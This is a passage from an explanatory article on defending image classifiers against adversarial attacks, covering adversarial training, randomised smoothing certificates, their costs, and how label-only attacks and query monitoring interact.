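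This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because three colleagues are a small sample. They also mislabelled some of the unaltered versions, so the attack did not cause all their errors. The prediction also extends far beyond any training run and assumes that the training method stays the same, but better methods do help. One network had less than a third as many weights as the previous record holder and was trained on more data with the same amount of compute. It was about one percentage point more robust.

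On ImageNet, Wang and colleagues saw no levelling off in robust accuracy, which rose from 53.0% to 68.2% under a 20-step attack as computing increased about 53-fold. Most of this gain came with a larger model and far more data, so it does not show what more computing alone would achieve.

### Randomised smoothing

Adversarial training gives no guarantee, because a stronger attack may always appear. Randomised smoothing gives one and works with any classifier. The service adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the picture, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved how much an attacker must alter the picture to change that label.

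Suppose a noisy copy of the picture gets the label "cat" with probability $p_A$ and the next most common label, "dog", with probability $p_B$. The attacker shifts the picture by an L2 distance $r$. The shift doesn't change the distribution of the noise perpendicular to it, so only the noise along the shift matters.

The classifier that loses the most cat votes is one that labels a copy "cat" whenever this component is below some cut-off. Before the shift, the cut-off is $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function $\Phi$. The shift brings every copy closer to the cut-off by $r$, so the probability of "cat" falls to no less than

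$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

By the same argument, the probability of "dog" rises to no more than $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + r/\sigma)$. "Cat" stays ahead as long as the first expression is larger than the second. Solving for $r$ gives the certified radius:

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the inverse terms are 1.28 and −1.28, so the radius is 0.64. If the attacker moves the picture by 0.3, "cat" still has a probability of at least 75%. At 0.64, each label could have a probability of 50%.

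The service can only estimate these probabilities by counting votes, so it uses a cautious lower limit for $p_A$. If all of 1,000 copies get the label "cat", the service can be 99.9% confident that $p_A$ is at least 0.993. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and all the remaining probability assigned to a single rival label, this certifies a radius of 1.23. A unanimous vote of 100,000 copies would certify a radius of 1.9 but take 100 times as much computing.

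More noise allows a larger certified radius but makes the picture harder to recognise. Cohen and co-authors trained the classifier on noisy pictures and certified 49% of ImageNet pictures at an L2 distance of 0.5. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and co-authors instead used a diffusion model to remove the noise from each copy in a single step, then gave the result to an ordinary classifier. This raised the figure to 71% without new training. DiffPure also cleans pictures with a diffusion model, but later attacks greatly reduced its accuracy. The certified 71% holds whether or not an attacker can compute useful gradients, because the proof treats the diffusion model and the classifier as one function.

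A network can also be certified if its outputs cannot change faster than its input. If the L2 distance between two lists of logits is never larger than the distance between the two pictures, a change of size $r$ can reduce one class's lead over another by at most $\sqrt{2}\,r$. A lead of 0.2 is then safe up to a distance of 0.14. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) cites a certified accuracy of 78.1% on CIFAR-10, which another group reached by training on a million generated pictures. Papers on such networks usually certify an L2 distance of 36/255, or 0.14. The leaderboard's best model for L2 changes of up to 0.5 has 87.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, but that accuracy is not certified.

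### What the protection leaves out

Certificates cover only the distance they were calculated for. An L2 radius of 0.5 on a 224 by 224 pixel image guarantees protection against L∞ changes of only 0.0013, a third of the smallest change an ordinary image file can store. The usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 is 12 times as large. The 71% certified by smoothing and the 71% robust accuracy of the ViT-g/14 model therefore apply to very different attackers. A certificate also guarantees only that the label will not change, not that it is correct. If a classifier labels a cat as a dog on 99% of noisy copies, the wrong answer gets a large certified radius. Published certified accuracies exclude such cases because researchers have the true labels, which a deployed service usually lacks.

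Adversarial training against one kind of change can also protect against some others. Wang and colleagues trained their largest model only against L∞ changes, but it kept 70.4% accuracy under L2 changes of up to 2. Under L1 changes of up to 75, measured by the total size of the individual changes, it kept only 46.7%.

Both defences also have drawbacks when nobody is attacking. Smoothing multiplies the computation needed for each answer by the number of noisy copies. An adversarially trained network runs at normal speed but makes more mistakes. Bunzel compared 184 robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design. The robust models' accuracy on unaltered images was on average 7.6 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points lower on ImageNet. For a service that classifies a million pictures a day, a drop of 7.6 points would mean 76,000 more errors daily.

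### Label-only attacks on robust models

Adversarial training makes label-only attacks succeed less often and take more queries. In MNIST tests by Chen and colleagues, HopSkipJumpAttack fooled a distilled network on nearly every image, but fooled an adversarially trained network on only about one in nine. More queries would probably not have helped much, since an attack with full access to gradients did no better.

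On the pictures where a robust network remains vulnerable, the attacker needs a better estimate of the gradient than against an ordinary network. Suppose the decision boundary is flat, all entries of the gradient are the same size, and the L∞ budget is 8/255. If an ordinary network changes its label after a shift of 1/255 along the exact signs of the gradient, the estimated signs need to be only an eighth as effective as the exact ones. If a robust network changes its label only at 6/255, they need to be three quarters as effective. Testing $B$ random directions at the boundary of a picture with $d$ colour values gets each sign right with probability $\Phi(\sqrt{2B/(\pi d)})$. For a CIFAR-10 picture, the attacker needs about 120 queries for the first network and 6,400 for the second. Attacks that flip blocks of signs may need fewer queries, but they too must get more of the signs right on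 a robust network.

Attacks on robust models are improving too. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* included adversarially trained models in its tests and reports that DPAttack did better than earlier label-only attacks, especially with few queries. Such improvements reduce the number of queries needed to fool a model on vulnerable pictures, but they don't change the model's decision boundary.

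Certificates limit these attacks more strictly. If an unaltered picture has a certified radius of 0.64, an attacker can't find an adversarial example closer than that, however many queries they make, apart from the small chance that the vote count was misleading.

### Is modest robustness enough if a service also monitors queries?

There is a good argument for combining adversarial training with detection of patterns across queries. Detection needs about 15 or more queries to recognise an attack, so attacks that finish sooner can escape it. Adversarial training makes such quick successes rarer, and an attacker who then needs thousands of queries per picture is easier to detect and needs more accounts. Since most known attackers use simple tricks, a service may have little reason to pay for stronger protection against gradient-based attacks.

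The argument is weaker if the attacker can choose among many pictures. The best CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard fails under attack on about 20% of the pictures it would otherwise label correctly. If ten pictures would serve the attacker equally well and each has an independent 20% chance of being vulnerable, the chance that at least one is vulnerable is 89%. The attacker can also download a robust model, craft adversarial examples against it and send only those that fool it. Query monitoring then has little to detect, though not all of these examples will fool the deployed classifier. Cropping, blurring or rewording may also get past the classifier, and robustness to small pixel changes does not guarantee robustness to them.

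Whether the combination is enough therefore depends mainly on how much harm a single failure can do. A photo-sharing site can remove a picture after a user reports it, so it may only need to make attacks slower and rarer. A malware filter needs stronger protection, because one delivered file can do the damage. Attackers can sometimes fool even the hardened version of Gmail's file-type classifier, so Gmail's malware filter also needs scanners that can catch malware when the classifier is wrong.
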